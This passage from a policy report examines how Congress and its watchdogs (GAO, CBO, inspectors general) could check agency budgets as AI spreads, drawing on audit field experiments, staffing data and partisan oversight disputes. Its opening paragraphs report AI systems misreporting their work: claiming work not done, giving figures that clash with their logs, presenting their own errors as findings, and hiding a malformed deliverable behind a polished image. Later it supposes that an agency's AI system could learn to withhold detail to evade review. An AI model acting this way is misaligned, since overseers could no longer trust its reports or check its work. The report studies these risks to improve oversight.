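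Access to underlying records matters for simpler kinds of checking too. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 AI agents carried out scientific research. AI reviews based only on a paper's text missed flaws, including errors in the code, that were caught by running the code and examining the data. In the Carnegie Mellon test, 114 of the 135 papers failed the scientific integrity check. Most of the failures involved models describing work they had not done, and some papers contained figures that contradicted the models' own work logs. Someone with only the papers would have had trouble noticing either problem, and a committee with only the budget justification is in the same position.

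A polished document can also hide poor work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a design task in which GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom. The picture was supposed to show a three-dimensional model, but the model was malformed and had no surface textures. The center built an AI judge that opened the delivered files and inspected them as a client would, but the center still concluded that human judges were necessary.

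AI systems also make mistakes when they investigate. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested on tasks from the research group Epoch AI met the standard the group expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was testing could write, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A checker that failed to read some of an agency's tables could likewise report that the agency had left out its costs. In Epoch's tests, the systems did better on clearly defined work such as data analysis than on open-ended work that required judgment. This suggests using AI to match budget requests against spending records before using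 it to judge how much a service should cost.

Monitors could test an AI checker on past budget justifications instead of stories and games. They could insert errors of known size, then count how many the checker found and how many sound figures it wrongly flagged. For years with closed books, they could also compare its cost estimates with what agencies spent. These tests would measure λ for arithmetic mistakes, inconsistent figures and bad forecasts, but not how well the checker finds slack, because past spending includes whatever slack the agency had.

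## Field studies of audits and of legislative staff

A test on past budget justifications would show whether a checker finds mistakes, but not how agencies behave when they expect a check. The best field evidence on that comes from Indonesia, Brazil, India and Chile, where chance or a secret score helped decide who faced which kind of audit. Most of these audits looked for theft or broken rules in money that officials had already spent, so they are better evidence on checking what a service costs now than on finding slack. The evidence on legislatures that gain or lose capacity is weaker because staff are not assigned at random.

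### Certain audits of village roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) reports a randomized trial in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road. A typical village received about $8,800 from a national program, more than its ordinary annual budget. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4 percent of these projects. In 283 of the villages, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain. They already had their plans and budgets by then, so the audits could affect spending but not the budget requests.

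To estimate what the roads cost, engineers dug ten holes in each one and measured the sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors collected prices from suppliers and asked workers about their wages. Olken's team also built four short test roads to learn how much material disappears without theft. About 27.7 percent of the reported spending was missing in villages that did not expect an audit, compared with 19.2 percent in villages that did. One version of the analysis found a reduction of only 4.8 points, which could be due to chance, but when Olken included smaller works such as culverts, the reduction was about 9 points in every version.

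Each audit cost $335 and reduced missing spending by $468, or about $1.40 for every dollar spent on audits. Villages that auditors had visited during construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards, which suggests that the threat of an audit caused most of the reduction. The audits reduced missing spending even though many people considered the audit agency itself corrupt, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*.

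Still, more than two-thirds of the missing money stayed missing in villages where an audit was certain. The simple model of penalties, in which padding never pays if an audit is certain, assumes that every audit leads to a penalty. The Indonesian auditors reported problems in 90 percent of the villages, but nearly all were procedural, such as improper tendering or missing receipts. Villages with worse paperwork tended to have more money missing, but a missing receipt does not prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. Audits had the largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years and so had the most to lose. Olken estimates that only about 6 percent of spending was missing in those villages.

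The prices in the villages' accounts matched market prices almost exactly. Officials hid all the missing money in the quantities, billing for rock the villages had not laid and work they had not paid for. This should worry anyone who plans to check budgets by computer. An AI system that compared each price with the market would have approved the accounts and missed the evidence, which was in the road itself.

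Officials may also have replaced some of the lost income by hiring relatives. The auditors did not examine who worked on the roads, and in audited villages relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the project. Olken treats this as only suggestive evidence of nepotism, because officials might also hire relatives because they trust them.

In a separate part of the trial, Olken invited hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40 percent, but missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. The invitations did reduce missing wages, which workers had a personal reason to recover, but not missing materials. Building on the same experiment, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, found that participation had a large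 effect, but only in villages without an audit. If that holds elsewhere, closer official oversight might partly replace public scrutiny instead of adding to it.

### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil's comptroller began choosing municipalities for audits by public lottery in 2003. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spends one or two weeks in each municipality, checking how it used federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent. They compared municipalities being audited for the first time with others that had been audited before. The lottery chose both groups at random for the later round, so the earlier audit should be the only systematic difference between them.

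Corruption here means the number of irregularities that auditors classed as moderate or severe, such as a contract awarded on terms that did not match the winning bid. The average municipality received 15 million reais a year in federal transfers, and Avis and colleagues estimate the saving at about 355,000 reais, or 2.4 percent of that. The estimate assumes that 8 percent fewer irregularities means 8 percent less diverted money.

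Fear of the courts seems to explain most of the effect. An audit raised the chance of later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction, by about 20 percent. In the model Avis and colleagues fitted to their data, legal penalties account for 72 percent of the fall in corruption, and voters for much less. In the same model, raising legal penalties by 10 percent reduces corruption by 9.8 percent. Raising the probability of an audit by 10 percent reduces it by 14.6 percent among first-term mayors and 9.3 percent among second-term mayors.

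Avis and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zamboni and Litschig that changed the risk of an audit directly. In 2009 the comptroller told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their risk of being audited by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20 percent.

However, Ferrali and Kim found in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* that senior bureaucrats stayed in office after an audit even when auditors had strong evidence of corruption.

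The lottery had no measurable effect on mismanagement, such as incomplete forms or badly stored medicine. Mismanagement in the Brazilian data is not the same as slack, but it is probably closer to slack than bribery is, so the result gives some reason to doubt that audits will remove slack. The managers of the imaginary benefits office may not know which part of their $60 million is unnecessary, whereas a mayor who takes bribes knows what to stop doing.

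News of an audit also reduced corruption in municipalities that the auditors had not visited. In municipalities with local AM radio, corruption fell by 7.5 percent for each neighboring municipality that was audited. Avis and colleagues found no such effect in municipalities without local media.

### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many heavily polluting factories must choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

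In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test another arrangement. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants to come under new rules for two years. The researchers assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

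Under the old rules, auditors in 29 percent of cases falsely reported that a plant met the pollution limit. The new rules made such reports 80 percent less likely. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

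The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the effect of each one is unknown. If agencies could choose and pay the company that certified their AI budget systems, that company would have the same reason to be lenient as auditors in Gujarat had under the old system. Congress could instead assign the evaluator, pay it from a separate fund and have staff repeat a random fifth of its checks. Repeating the checks would also help staff catch guesses that an AI checker presented as findings.

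### Audits that discourage good procedures

Chile's government wanted public bodies to buy more through open auctions, but Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024), in *Distortion by Audit*, found that audits led these bodies to hold fewer auctions. Competition among suppliers fell, and more contracts went to small, local and incumbent firms.

In 2011 and 2012, the Chilean comptroller gave public bodies a secret score based largely on their size. Among medium-risk bodies, those just above a cutoff score were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited than those just below it, but the two groups should otherwise have been similar. Gerardino and colleagues compared the two groups' later purchases. Bodies just above the cutoff made a smaller share of their purchases by value through auctions, by 7 to 9 percentage points, and a larger share through direct contracts, in which officials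 pick the supplier, by 6 to 8 points. Officials justified more than half of the increase in direct contracts by claiming an emergency, a reason that is easy to overuse.

These figures understate the effect of an actual audit, because many bodies above the cutoff were not audited and some below it were. Adjusting for this gives a shift of 34 to 49 points. Gerardino and colleagues warn against relying on that estimate, because the difference in audit risk at the cutoff was too small to support it. The effect was also temporary, falling by about half in the second year.

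The auditors' checklist seems to have been the cause. To investigate, the comptroller did extra audits of 105 contracts and recorded every check.

| Average per contract | Auction | Direct contract |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 51 | 19 |
| Infractions found | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Chance of a formal follow-up investigation | 24% | 12% |

About one check in eleven found an infraction, both in auctions and in direct contracts. Officials were therefore making mistakes at roughly the same rate in each, but auctions gave auditors many more chances to find them. Officials also took being caught seriously. In a survey of 213 procurement officers, 73 percent thought it would be at least as bad as losing 5 percent of their salary.

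The shift away from auctions probably raised the prices the public paid. Prices rose by 10 to 15 percent among goods that had comparable units and showed a large shift away from auctions. These goods are only a small part of all purchases, so Gerardino and colleagues treat the increase as suggestive.

AI could make the same problem worse in budget review, because it saves the most work on checks where an agency has left detailed records. Suppose a committee's system runs 500 checks on a request that itemizes every cost, but only ten on a request for a lump sum. If both contain mistakes at the same rate, the itemized request will produce 50 times as many findings. An agency's budget system could learn from past reviews to submit fewer details, even if nobody told it to avoid scrutiny.

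Such lessons could also spread quickly. In Chile, 80 percent of the surveyed officers had learned about the auditing process from other public bodies, mostly through joint training, documents and conversations. If one contractor supplied budget systems to 40 agencies, a single audit could change the requests of all of them. This would help if the lesson were that auditors catch padding, as it was in the Brazilian towns with local radio, but would do harm if the lesson were to ask for lump sums.

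As remedies, Gerardino and colleagues suggest that auditors check only a sample of the steps in a long procedure, look harder at the reasons officials give for using a short one, or audit the short one more often. A committee could similarly judge agencies by errors per check instead of total errors, and treat a missing cost breakdown as a finding in itself.

### Legislatures that lost their experienced members

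American states differ widely in how much their legislators earn, how long they meet and how many staff they employ. Political scientists call legislatures with higher pay, longer sessions and more staff "professional." Staff may not be the reason for any difference between professional legislatures and others in their control over agencies, because states did not acquire these resources by chance. *State Legislatures as Institutions* describes an organized campaign for all three in the 1960s. According to *Legislative Policy Making in the American States*, many legislatures later became more professional to strengthen their oversight of the bureaucracy.

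A legislature that wants control is therefore likely to hire staff and also to hold more hearings, ask harder questions and cut more requests. A comparison between states would overstate the effect of staff by including the effects of these other efforts. It could also understate the effect of staff, if legislatures hire them because they are losing control.

Term limits offer a partial way around the problem because they force experienced members out whether or not the legislature wants to lose them. Kousser's *Term Limits and the Dismantling of State Legislative Professionalism* (2005) measured how much legislatures in states with term limits changed their governors' budget proposals, focusing on health and education, where legislators have some discretion. According to adambrown.info's summary of the book, Kousser found that less experienced and less professional legislatures had less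 influence over the budget relative to the governor.

Other work on term limits reached similar conclusions. The Public Policy Institute of California found that the state's legislature became less likely to alter the governor's budget after term limits, and that its oversight of the executive may have weakened. *Look at term limits*, an article on a joint study by several legislative organizations and political scientists, says the shift of power toward governors is most apparent in budgeting.

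Even term limits are not adopted at random. Boushey and McGrath (2016) note that supporters of term limits explicitly want weaker legislatures, so the states that adopt them may already have had strong governors or unpopular legislators. A well-known survey by Carey and colleagues asked all the country's state legislators about their influence, and 40 percent answered. *Term limits in the state legislatures*, on adambrown.info, points out that the survey can show only that answers differ between states with and without term limits. Comparing the same state before and after it adopts term limits is better because this removes any difference between states that stays constant, but it does not remove the effect of a recession or a new governor that arrived at about the same time.

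Changes to the governor's budget are also a flawed measure of scrutiny, because a legislature can rewrite the budget to pay for members' favorite projects without testing any cost estimates. When it makes fewer changes, it has probably lost influence, but the agencies may not have gained any slack.

Kousser explains the result with a bargaining model in which the side that can wait longer gets more of what it wants. Term limits make legislators less willing to draw out negotiations, and better information would not solve that problem. A committee could have an excellent AI estimate that a service needs only $48 million and still grant $60 million because its members were unwilling to go through a long dispute.

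Outside budgeting, researchers have studied legislatures' influence through nursing home inspections, which state agencies carry out every year and which provide a countable record of what the agencies do. In *Oversight Capabilities in the States* (2015), Boehmke and Shipan ask whether agencies' actions follow legislators' preferences and whether professional legislatures are better at getting what they want. In a related study, *Subverting Administrative Oversight*, Boehmke found that inspectors reported fewer problems at homes that contributed to legislators' campaigns, particularly in states with less professional legislatures. This suggests that a legislature may use its power over an agency to protect a donor, although the homes that contributed may have been better run, since the study could control only for the characteristics it recorded.

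### A larger information gap

Olken and the Brazilian comptroller changed the probability of an audit, Duflo and colleagues changed the auditors' incentives, and term limits changed how long legislators could serve. None of these changes gave the agency the much larger informational advantage over its overseer that an AI-run agency might have.

The difference matters because officials respond to the chance of a penalty, which depends on how likely an audit is and how reliable it is. Suppose a committee audits 20 percent of requests and its audits detect padding 80 percent of the time. An agency that pads its request then has a 16 percent chance of getting caught. If AI lets the committee audit twice as many requests but also makes the agency's estimates so hard to follow that audits detect padding only 40 percent of the time, the chance is still 16 percent. In either case, the penalty has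 to be more than five times the padding to deter it.

The field results should apply best where auditors can measure something outside the agency's files. Engineers can check a bill for a road by digging up the road, whether a village official or an AI system wrote the bill, but they have no similar way to check a forecast of next year's disability claims.

Congress could adapt the Indonesian trial by choosing a random half of several hundred similar budget lines and telling agencies, before they prepared their requests, that staff with AI tools would test those lines. It could then check a sample of requests from each half against independent cost estimates and compare the results. It would also need to watch for money moving into lines it did not test, as purchases moved out of auctions in Chile. To learn whether a larger information gap weakens the effect, it could compare the effect in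 agencies that prepare their estimates with AI and in agencies that do not. But agencies choose whether to use AI, so that comparison would have the same weakness as comparing legislatures that choose how many staff to hire.

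## The record of the four monitors: staff, money, access and results

The monitors have few staff to spare for a trial on several hundred budget lines. They also have trouble getting records from agencies, and many legislators want to see the results only when the other party holds the White House.

### Staff and money

Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted 137 people working for the House Appropriations Committee. Petersen and Wolanin (2023), in *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022*, counted 131 working for the Senate committee in 2022. These counts suggest that about 270 people handle all twelve annual spending bills. Both come from congressional telephone directories, which may omit some staff and list others who have left.

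Appropriations staff review about $1.8 trillion in discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets every year, or nearly $7 billion per staff member. The total is an estimate based on the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026), which puts the $7.26 billion that Congress gave the legislative branch for fiscal 2026 at about 0.4 percent of all discretionary spending. Because that percentage is rounded, the amount per staff member could be anywhere from $6 billion to $8 billion. Someone who spent 2,000 hours a year only reading requests would have to cover about $3.4 million an hour. Staff also draft the bills and prepare hearings, and some work for the majority and others for the minority, so two people may read the same request.

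The two committees cost $54 million in fiscal 2026, about $30 for every $1 million they review. A 10 percent increase would pay for itself if the extra staff removed one dollar of padding from every $335,000 of requests. That threshold seems low, but nobody has measured how much padding extra staff would find.

The staffs of the House and Senate appropriations committees have both grown a little. The House committee had 118 staff in 2014 and the Senate committee had 115 in 2013. But total House committee staff fell from 1,891 in 1977 to 1,170 in 2023, with most of the loss in 1995, when a new Republican majority took over. House appropriators therefore have fewer colleagues on other committees who follow a program closely enough to tell them whether a request looks odd. Senate committee staff grew by 10 percent between 1977 and 2022.

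CBO has fewer than 300 employees and asked for $76.3 million for fiscal 2027, 2 percent more than the year before. Roll Call reported that pay and benefits make up 85 percent of the request. Information technology makes up another 11.7 percent, or about $9 million. The House committee's bill would give CBO the full amount. Little of this money goes toward finding out what an agency's services should cost.

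GAO is much larger but shrinking. It had more than 5,000 employees in the early 1990s. The recent figures below come from testimony by its acting head, Brown.

| GAO | Fiscal 2025, actual | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | $811.9 million | $811.9 million | $860.1 million |
| Other funds | $111.7 million | $91.4 million | $50.3 million |
| Total | $923.6 million | $903.3 million | $910.3 million |
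| Staff (full-time equivalents) | 3,556 | 3,353 | 3,210 |

GAO asked Congress for 5.9 percent more and still expected to lose 4.2 percent of its staff, because its other funds would fall by $41 million. Those funds include fees and special grants for auditing pandemic and disaster spending. Its total funding would rise by less than 1 percent, which is not enough to cover higher pay and health care costs.

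Almost 200 people had already left GAO by the spring of 2026, according to FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures*. The information technology group, which GAO would need for any serious use of AI, was among the hardest hit. Brown told House members that GAO might take longer to start new audits because of the departures. In budget review, such a delay can mean that an audit is finished only after the vote.

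The legislative branch's share of discretionary spending has stayed at roughly 0.4 percent since the mid-1970s, and its funding in 2026 was about 8 percent higher than in 2010 after inflation. But a growing part of that money goes to security. The Capitol Police received $852 million in fiscal 2026, more than GAO.

#### Inspectors general

More than 70 inspector general offices oversee the federal government. On January 24, 2025, President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. That September a federal judge found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. By November the president had fired or demoted at least 20, according to Colorado Politics' *Senate and Trump on a collision course* (2025).

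The offices stayed open, usually under acting heads, so audits could continue. The greater harm may be that auditors become less willing to report what they find. In Gujarat, auditors reported far more truthfully once the plants they inspected no longer chose and paid them. An inspector general who can be fired without notice is closer to the position of those auditors before the change, and has an obvious reason not to tell Congress that the agency padded its request.

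The inspectors general also share a council, which trains their staff and runs a website where they publish reports. When fiscal 2026 began in October 2025, OMB withheld the council's money and the website went offline. OMB later released part of the funds.

### What GAO's savings figure measures

GAO reported $62.7 billion in financial benefits for fiscal 2025, about $77 for every dollar of its appropriation. A financial benefit is a saving, an avoided cost or additional revenue that follows when Congress or an agency acts on GAO's work. GAO takes many of the underlying estimates from agencies or CBO, but its own staff decide how much credit to claim.

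That credit is sometimes hard to assign. Brown's testimony lists the limits on state health care provider taxes, which CBO expects to save $191 billion, among the provisions to which GAO's work contributed. Congress had other reasons to pass them, and nobody can say how much it would have saved without GAO. The category of savings is also broad, since these limits reduce federal payments to states rather than the cost of running a federal office.

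The figure does not measure how much slack remains. Suppose GAO examines the imaginary benefits office, which has $12 million of slack, and finds $3 million of it. If the office cuts the $3 million, GAO can count that amount, but no statistics include the other $9 million. If the office ignores the recommendation, GAO counts nothing, even though its auditors did the same work.

A rise in GAO's total financial benefits could therefore mean that auditors had improved or that agencies had become more wasteful. If AI-run agencies produced estimates that GAO could not follow, the total would probably fall, as it would if the agencies had become more efficient, so a committee that watched only this total could not tell which had happened.

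GAO's open recommendations may be more informative. As of October 2025, GAO estimated that acting on them could save between $132 billion and $251 billion, two to four times the savings it reported for the year. Agencies and Congress do act on many recommendations. By August 2025, for example, agencies had carried out about 84 percent of the more than 4,000 that GAO had made on cybersecurity since 2010. But agencies or Congress often don't use the ways to save money that GAO has already found, and better tools for finding waste would not change that.

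### How accurate CBO is, and at what

CBO regularly compares its old projections of spending, revenue and the economy with what happened, and publishes the errors. Few agencies test their own forecasts this way. The reviews are useful for judging CBO's forecasting, but an accurate forecast of spending doesn't mean the money was well spent.

CBO's estimates for individual laws are harder to check than its projections. Testing the $191 billion figure would require knowing what the government would have spent over ten years if Congress had not changed the rules, and no later accounts will show that. An agency's claim about what would happen if Congress cut its budget has the same problem.

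The most prominent criticism of CBO is political. President Trump called its estimates of his legislation "ridiculous and unpatriotic" and accused it of partisan bias, according to Roll Call's *Congressional agencies look for boost amid government downsizing*. CBO's published errors can help test that accusation. A biased office would tend to make one party's bills look too expensive and the other's too cheap, while an office that was just bad at forecasting would miss in both directions. One unwelcome estimate or large mistake is not enough to tell the two apart.

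### The argument over GAO's size

House Republicans have tried twice to cut GAO's funding sharply. For fiscal 2026 they proposed $415.4 million, about half of its previous appropriation (Bloomberg Government, *Deep Cuts to GAO Proposed in House Legislative Spending Measure*, 2025). The Senate did not agree, and the final law kept funding flat. In May 2026 the House committee voted 34 to 28 for $611.9 million in fiscal 2027, a cut of about a quarter. The Senate's draft would provide the full $860 million (Heller, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, 2026). By early December Congress had enacted neither figure, and GAO was operating under the stopgap law.

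The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Legislative Branch* estimates that the House bill would eliminate over 1,000 GAO jobs. GAO's request supports that estimate. It budgets about $233,000 per employee, so the $248 million difference between the request and the House figure would pay for about 1,065 people.

Supporters of the cut have made two different arguments, the first of which is about money. Roll Call reported that the committee's chair, Tom Cole, described the bill as a matter of stewardship and of investing taxpayers' dollars responsibly. This argument would be more persuasive if the committee had identified which audits were not worth their cost. The $200 million saved is about 0.01 percent of discretionary spending.

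The second argument is that GAO has exceeded its role. OMB says that an arm of Congress has no authority over the administration, and its director, Russell Vought, has said that GAO shouldn't exist. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reports that when GAO concluded in September 2026 that the president could not withhold funds until they expired, Vought accused GAO of becoming "hyper partisan" and of changing its position depending on which party held the White House. Republicans made a similar complaint under President Biden, when GAO found a halt in border wall spending legal a year after finding President Trump's halt in military aid to Ukraine illegal.

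Pasachoff, Glass and colleagues (2026) reply in *GAO data reveal the decline of ordinary appropriations law* that GAO has ruled against both parties. It found no violation when the first Trump administration transferred $1.8 billion to the border wall, and in June 2026 it found that the Biden administration had broken spending law by creating a board on disinformation. These examples count against the charge that GAO applies different rules to each party. They can't prove that it is neutral, because the disputes differ and a neutral GAO need not rule against each party equally often.

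Even if the charge were right, a general budget cut would be a strange remedy. Pasachoff and colleagues count only 12 GAO decisions on the second Trump administration's use of appropriations in its first eighteen months. Rulings like these can occupy only a small part of GAO's staff, so the cut would fall mostly on ordinary audits.

GAO's defenders point to its results. Rosa DeLauro, the committee's senior Democrat, said that "GAO is what DOGE pretended to be," referring to the administration's cost-cutting department. *Weakening GAO Harms Taxpayers and Decreases Accountability*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, argues that a smaller GAO would find fewer savings and keep members waiting longer for answers. That is probably true, but the size of the loss is uncertain. At the average return of $77 per dollar, a $200 million cut would mean losing about $15 billion a year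 in benefits. GAO would presumably try to limit the loss by dropping its least productive work first, but Congress sets most of its work, so it has limited freedom to choose. Because today's benefits come largely from audits of earlier years, a cut could look harmless for a while.

### Records the monitors cannot get

A monitor can have excellent staff and still fail because the agency will not hand over its records. Suppose an AI checker finds padding 90 percent of the time when it has the records, and agencies supply them for half of the requests. Without records the checker finds nothing, so its overall reliability λ is

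0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

Improving the checker to 99 percent raises λ only to about 0.50, while keeping the original checker and getting the records for three-quarters of requests raises it to about 0.68.

At a hearing in November 2026, Senator Gary Peters accused OMB of refusing to cooperate with several GAO audits. The witness, Eric Ueland, an OMB deputy director whom the president has nominated to run GAO, disputed the conclusions that Peters drew from his testimony. FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’* describes such refusals as common among the administration's agencies. Nobody publishes a count of the records that GAO requested and did not receive, so it is hard to establish how common refusals are.

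The best-documented case of lost access involves apportionments, the documents OMB uses to release an agency's money in portions. A 2022 law requires OMB to post them online. In March 2025 OMB took the site down, arguing that the documents revealed sensitive deliberations. Outside groups sued, and OMB restored the site that August after losing in court. For about five months, appropriators could not use the site to see whether agencies were getting the money Congress had granted, or on what conditions.

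Sometimes the records do not exist in a usable form. Federal agencies often pay one another for services, but witnesses from GAO and the Congressional Research Service told a House subcommittee in September 2026 that comprehensive data on these agreements is lacking and that they could not fully account for how many there are, what they cost or whether they work, according to another issue of Steptoe's *The Topline*. An AI system could search the agreements if someone collected them, but it could not reconstruct costs that no agency had recorded.

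Money can also bypass the committees that would ask for records. For fiscal 2027 the administration wanted $350 billion of defense spending through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget laws by simple majority. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration requested $17.12 billion for Golden Dome through reconciliation and only $400 million through the regular defense bill. About 98 percent of the program's money would have avoided the annual review, in which appropriators can demand a spending plan before they pay. The Senate committee responded by putting $9.4 billion for Golden Dome into its regular bill. House appropriators called the administration's approach "risky and uncoordinated".

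#### Withheld funds and the right to sue

The House bill would also bar GAO from suing over withheld funds unless both chambers first passed a resolution allowing the suit. An amendment to remove this provision failed in committee, 28 to 34. The Senate's draft has no such bar, and the enacted fiscal 2026 law dropped an earlier version. The provision's text concerns the 1974 law on impoundment, a president's refusal to spend money that Congress has granted, although POGO's letter describes the provision as limiting suits for agency records.

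GAO has used this power to sue only once, against President Ford, so on that record the bar would change little. But in 2025 the Supreme Court suggested that the head of GAO may be the only person entitled to sue under the 1974 law (Morley, 2025, *Lawmakers Launch Bipartisan Process to Select New GAO Head*). If so, a president whose party controlled either chamber could withhold money without much fear of a suit under that law.

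GAO has found that the administration violated the impoundment law 12 times, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say*. Days before fiscal 2026 ended, the president proposed cancelling another $810 million, too late for Congress to act before the money expired. In 2025, the Supreme Court let a similar move involving $4.9 billion go ahead while litigation continued, without deciding whether it was legal.

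These disputes are about who controls money after Congress grants it, not whether an agency asked for too much, but they still matter for cost review. Congress might give the benefits office $60 million, and OMB might let it spend only $50 million. If the office still decides a million claims, the year's accounts will show a cost of $50 a claim, which a monitor who doesn't know about the withheld $10 million could mistake for efficiency. If the office decides fewer claims, the queue will be longer, and the monitor could mistake that for mismanagement.

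### Whether legislators want to know

In the formal models, the legislature wants to learn an agency's true cost, and only the expense of an audit holds it back, but real legislators also belong to parties. Pasachoff and colleagues read GAO's formal decisions on appropriations law since 2001 and recorded who requested each one.

| President | Requests from Congress | Agencies' share of all requests |
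|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | Split about evenly among Democrats, Republicans and bipartisan groups | Almost half |
| Obama | Almost two-thirds Republican, a quarter bipartisan, over 10 percent Democratic | More than half |
| Trump, first term | Over 80 percent Democratic, just under 10 percent each Republican and bipartisan | 30 percent |
| Biden | Only Republican, and very few | More than half |
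| Trump, second term, to July 2026 | Only Democratic | None |

Twenty years ago, members of the president's own party regularly asked GAO whether his administration was spending money legally, but none did under the last two presidents. The questions have also become more contentious. Pasachoff and colleagues scored each decision from 1, for an accounting matter such as whether an agency could subsidize employee parking, to 3, for a dispute over a campaign promise or major public controversy. Most decisions under Bush and Obama scored 1, but none has under the second Trump administration.

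The drop in agencies' requests for GAO rulings may matter as much as the partisanship. When an agency asked GAO for a ruling, it had to describe its own problem, sometimes including a mistake it had already made. Congress got that information without having to look for it. Agencies may still ask for informal advice, which the published decisions do not include.

A small change to the audit formula captures the political problem. If an audit would embarrass a legislator's own party, the legislator's expected gain is

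λ × padding − k − e

where e is the cost of the embarrassment. With λ = 0.8, suspected padding of 30 and an audit cost k of 20, an audit is worth 4 to someone who does not mind the result. If e is 10, it is worth −6. An AI tool that halved k would bring the gain back to 4, so cheaper audits can overcome mild reluctance. But if e is above 24, the legislator would turn down even a free audit.

Legislators seem to mind less when the subject is ordinary costs. GAO routinely works for the leaders of more than 90 percent of standing committees, and about half of its ongoing work is required by laws, which need votes from both chambers. The fiscal 2026 spending laws drew on GAO's findings in more than 30 instructions to agencies. In fiscal 2025 GAO also helped members privately with appropriations-law questions 218 times, although it does not report the members' parties.

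Even on the high-profile disputes, several senators from the president's Republican Party, including the appropriations chair, Susan Collins, have raised concerns about late requests to cancel spending. The New Republic's *Trump Is Sneaking One of His Cronies Into a Critical Post* reports that members of both parties have pressed GAO to sue over more than $1 billion withheld from education and health research. So partisanship has not ended the demand for oversight, but it has made public requests for it depend heavily on who is president.

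An AI-run permit office would probably score 1 at first, and both parties might welcome an audit of its costs. If a president promoted the system as proof that AI could shrink the government, the score could rise to 3. Members of the president's party would then have a reason not to request an audit, and requests from the other party would look like attacks. A law requiring audits would help avoid this if it passed before anyone knew which party's project the audits would embarrass.

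Who leads GAO next could affect whether members of Congress believe its answers. A ten-member congressional commission is supposed to recommend at least three candidates to the president, but Eric Ueland's nomination went ahead without that process. A Senate committee approved it 8 to 7 along party lines on December 1, 2026. FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* quotes an open letter in which 540 former GAO employees warned that if one party regards the office's leadership as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss". Ueland has promised to act in a nonpartisan way. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, thought the White House had followed the letter of the law but was not sure about its spirit, according to WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*.

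The full Senate had not voted by early December. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and if the pattern in GAO's requests holds, the new majority will want far more oversight of the administration than the old one did. A head of GAO confirmed before then would serve for 15 years, long enough for each party's demand for oversight to rise and fall several times.

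## How agencies already use AI in budget work and reports to Congress

Agencies have begun to use AI on the documents the monitors read. Most known uses involve searching those documents or drafting new ones. A few come closer to estimating costs, and some help officials decide which grants to keep. No AI system in the known cases sets the cost of a service or the size of a budget request.

### Finding answers and deadlines

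In 2024, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) received at least 15 questions a day about its budget and spent an estimated thousands of hours a year answering them. According to GovConWire's *DHS CTO Chris Kraft on Government Applications of GenAI*, FEMA loaded its 500-page budget justification into a generative AI tool that drafted replies. Chris Kraft, who had worked on the tool before moving to FEMA's parent department, Homeland Security, said finance staff would review every draft in several rounds before anyone outside saw it.

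Fifteen questions a day is about 3,750 in a working year. If "thousands of hours" means 4,000, each answer used to take a little over an hour, so many of the questions probably needed only a search through the document.

FEMA used a program called TruEra to measure the relevance, accuracy and "groundedness" of the answers. An answer is grounded if the source document supports it, so if the justification overstates the cost of a warehouse, an answer that repeats the figure is still grounded. Kraft had no results to report, because the tool was only a couple of weeks old and Kraft had already left.

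Later accounts of the tool add little. FedScoop's *Christopher Kraft*, a short profile, calls it FEMA OCFO GPT and says it greatly improved efficiency, but gives no figures. The consulting firm Deloitte, which sells AI systems to agencies, describes what seems to be the same tool under another name in *Readying federal CFOs to unleash AI for cost recovery and operational efficiency*. Deloitte claims shorter processing times, but the only numbers it gives are the 15 questions a day and the thousands of hours that FEMA spent before it had the tool.

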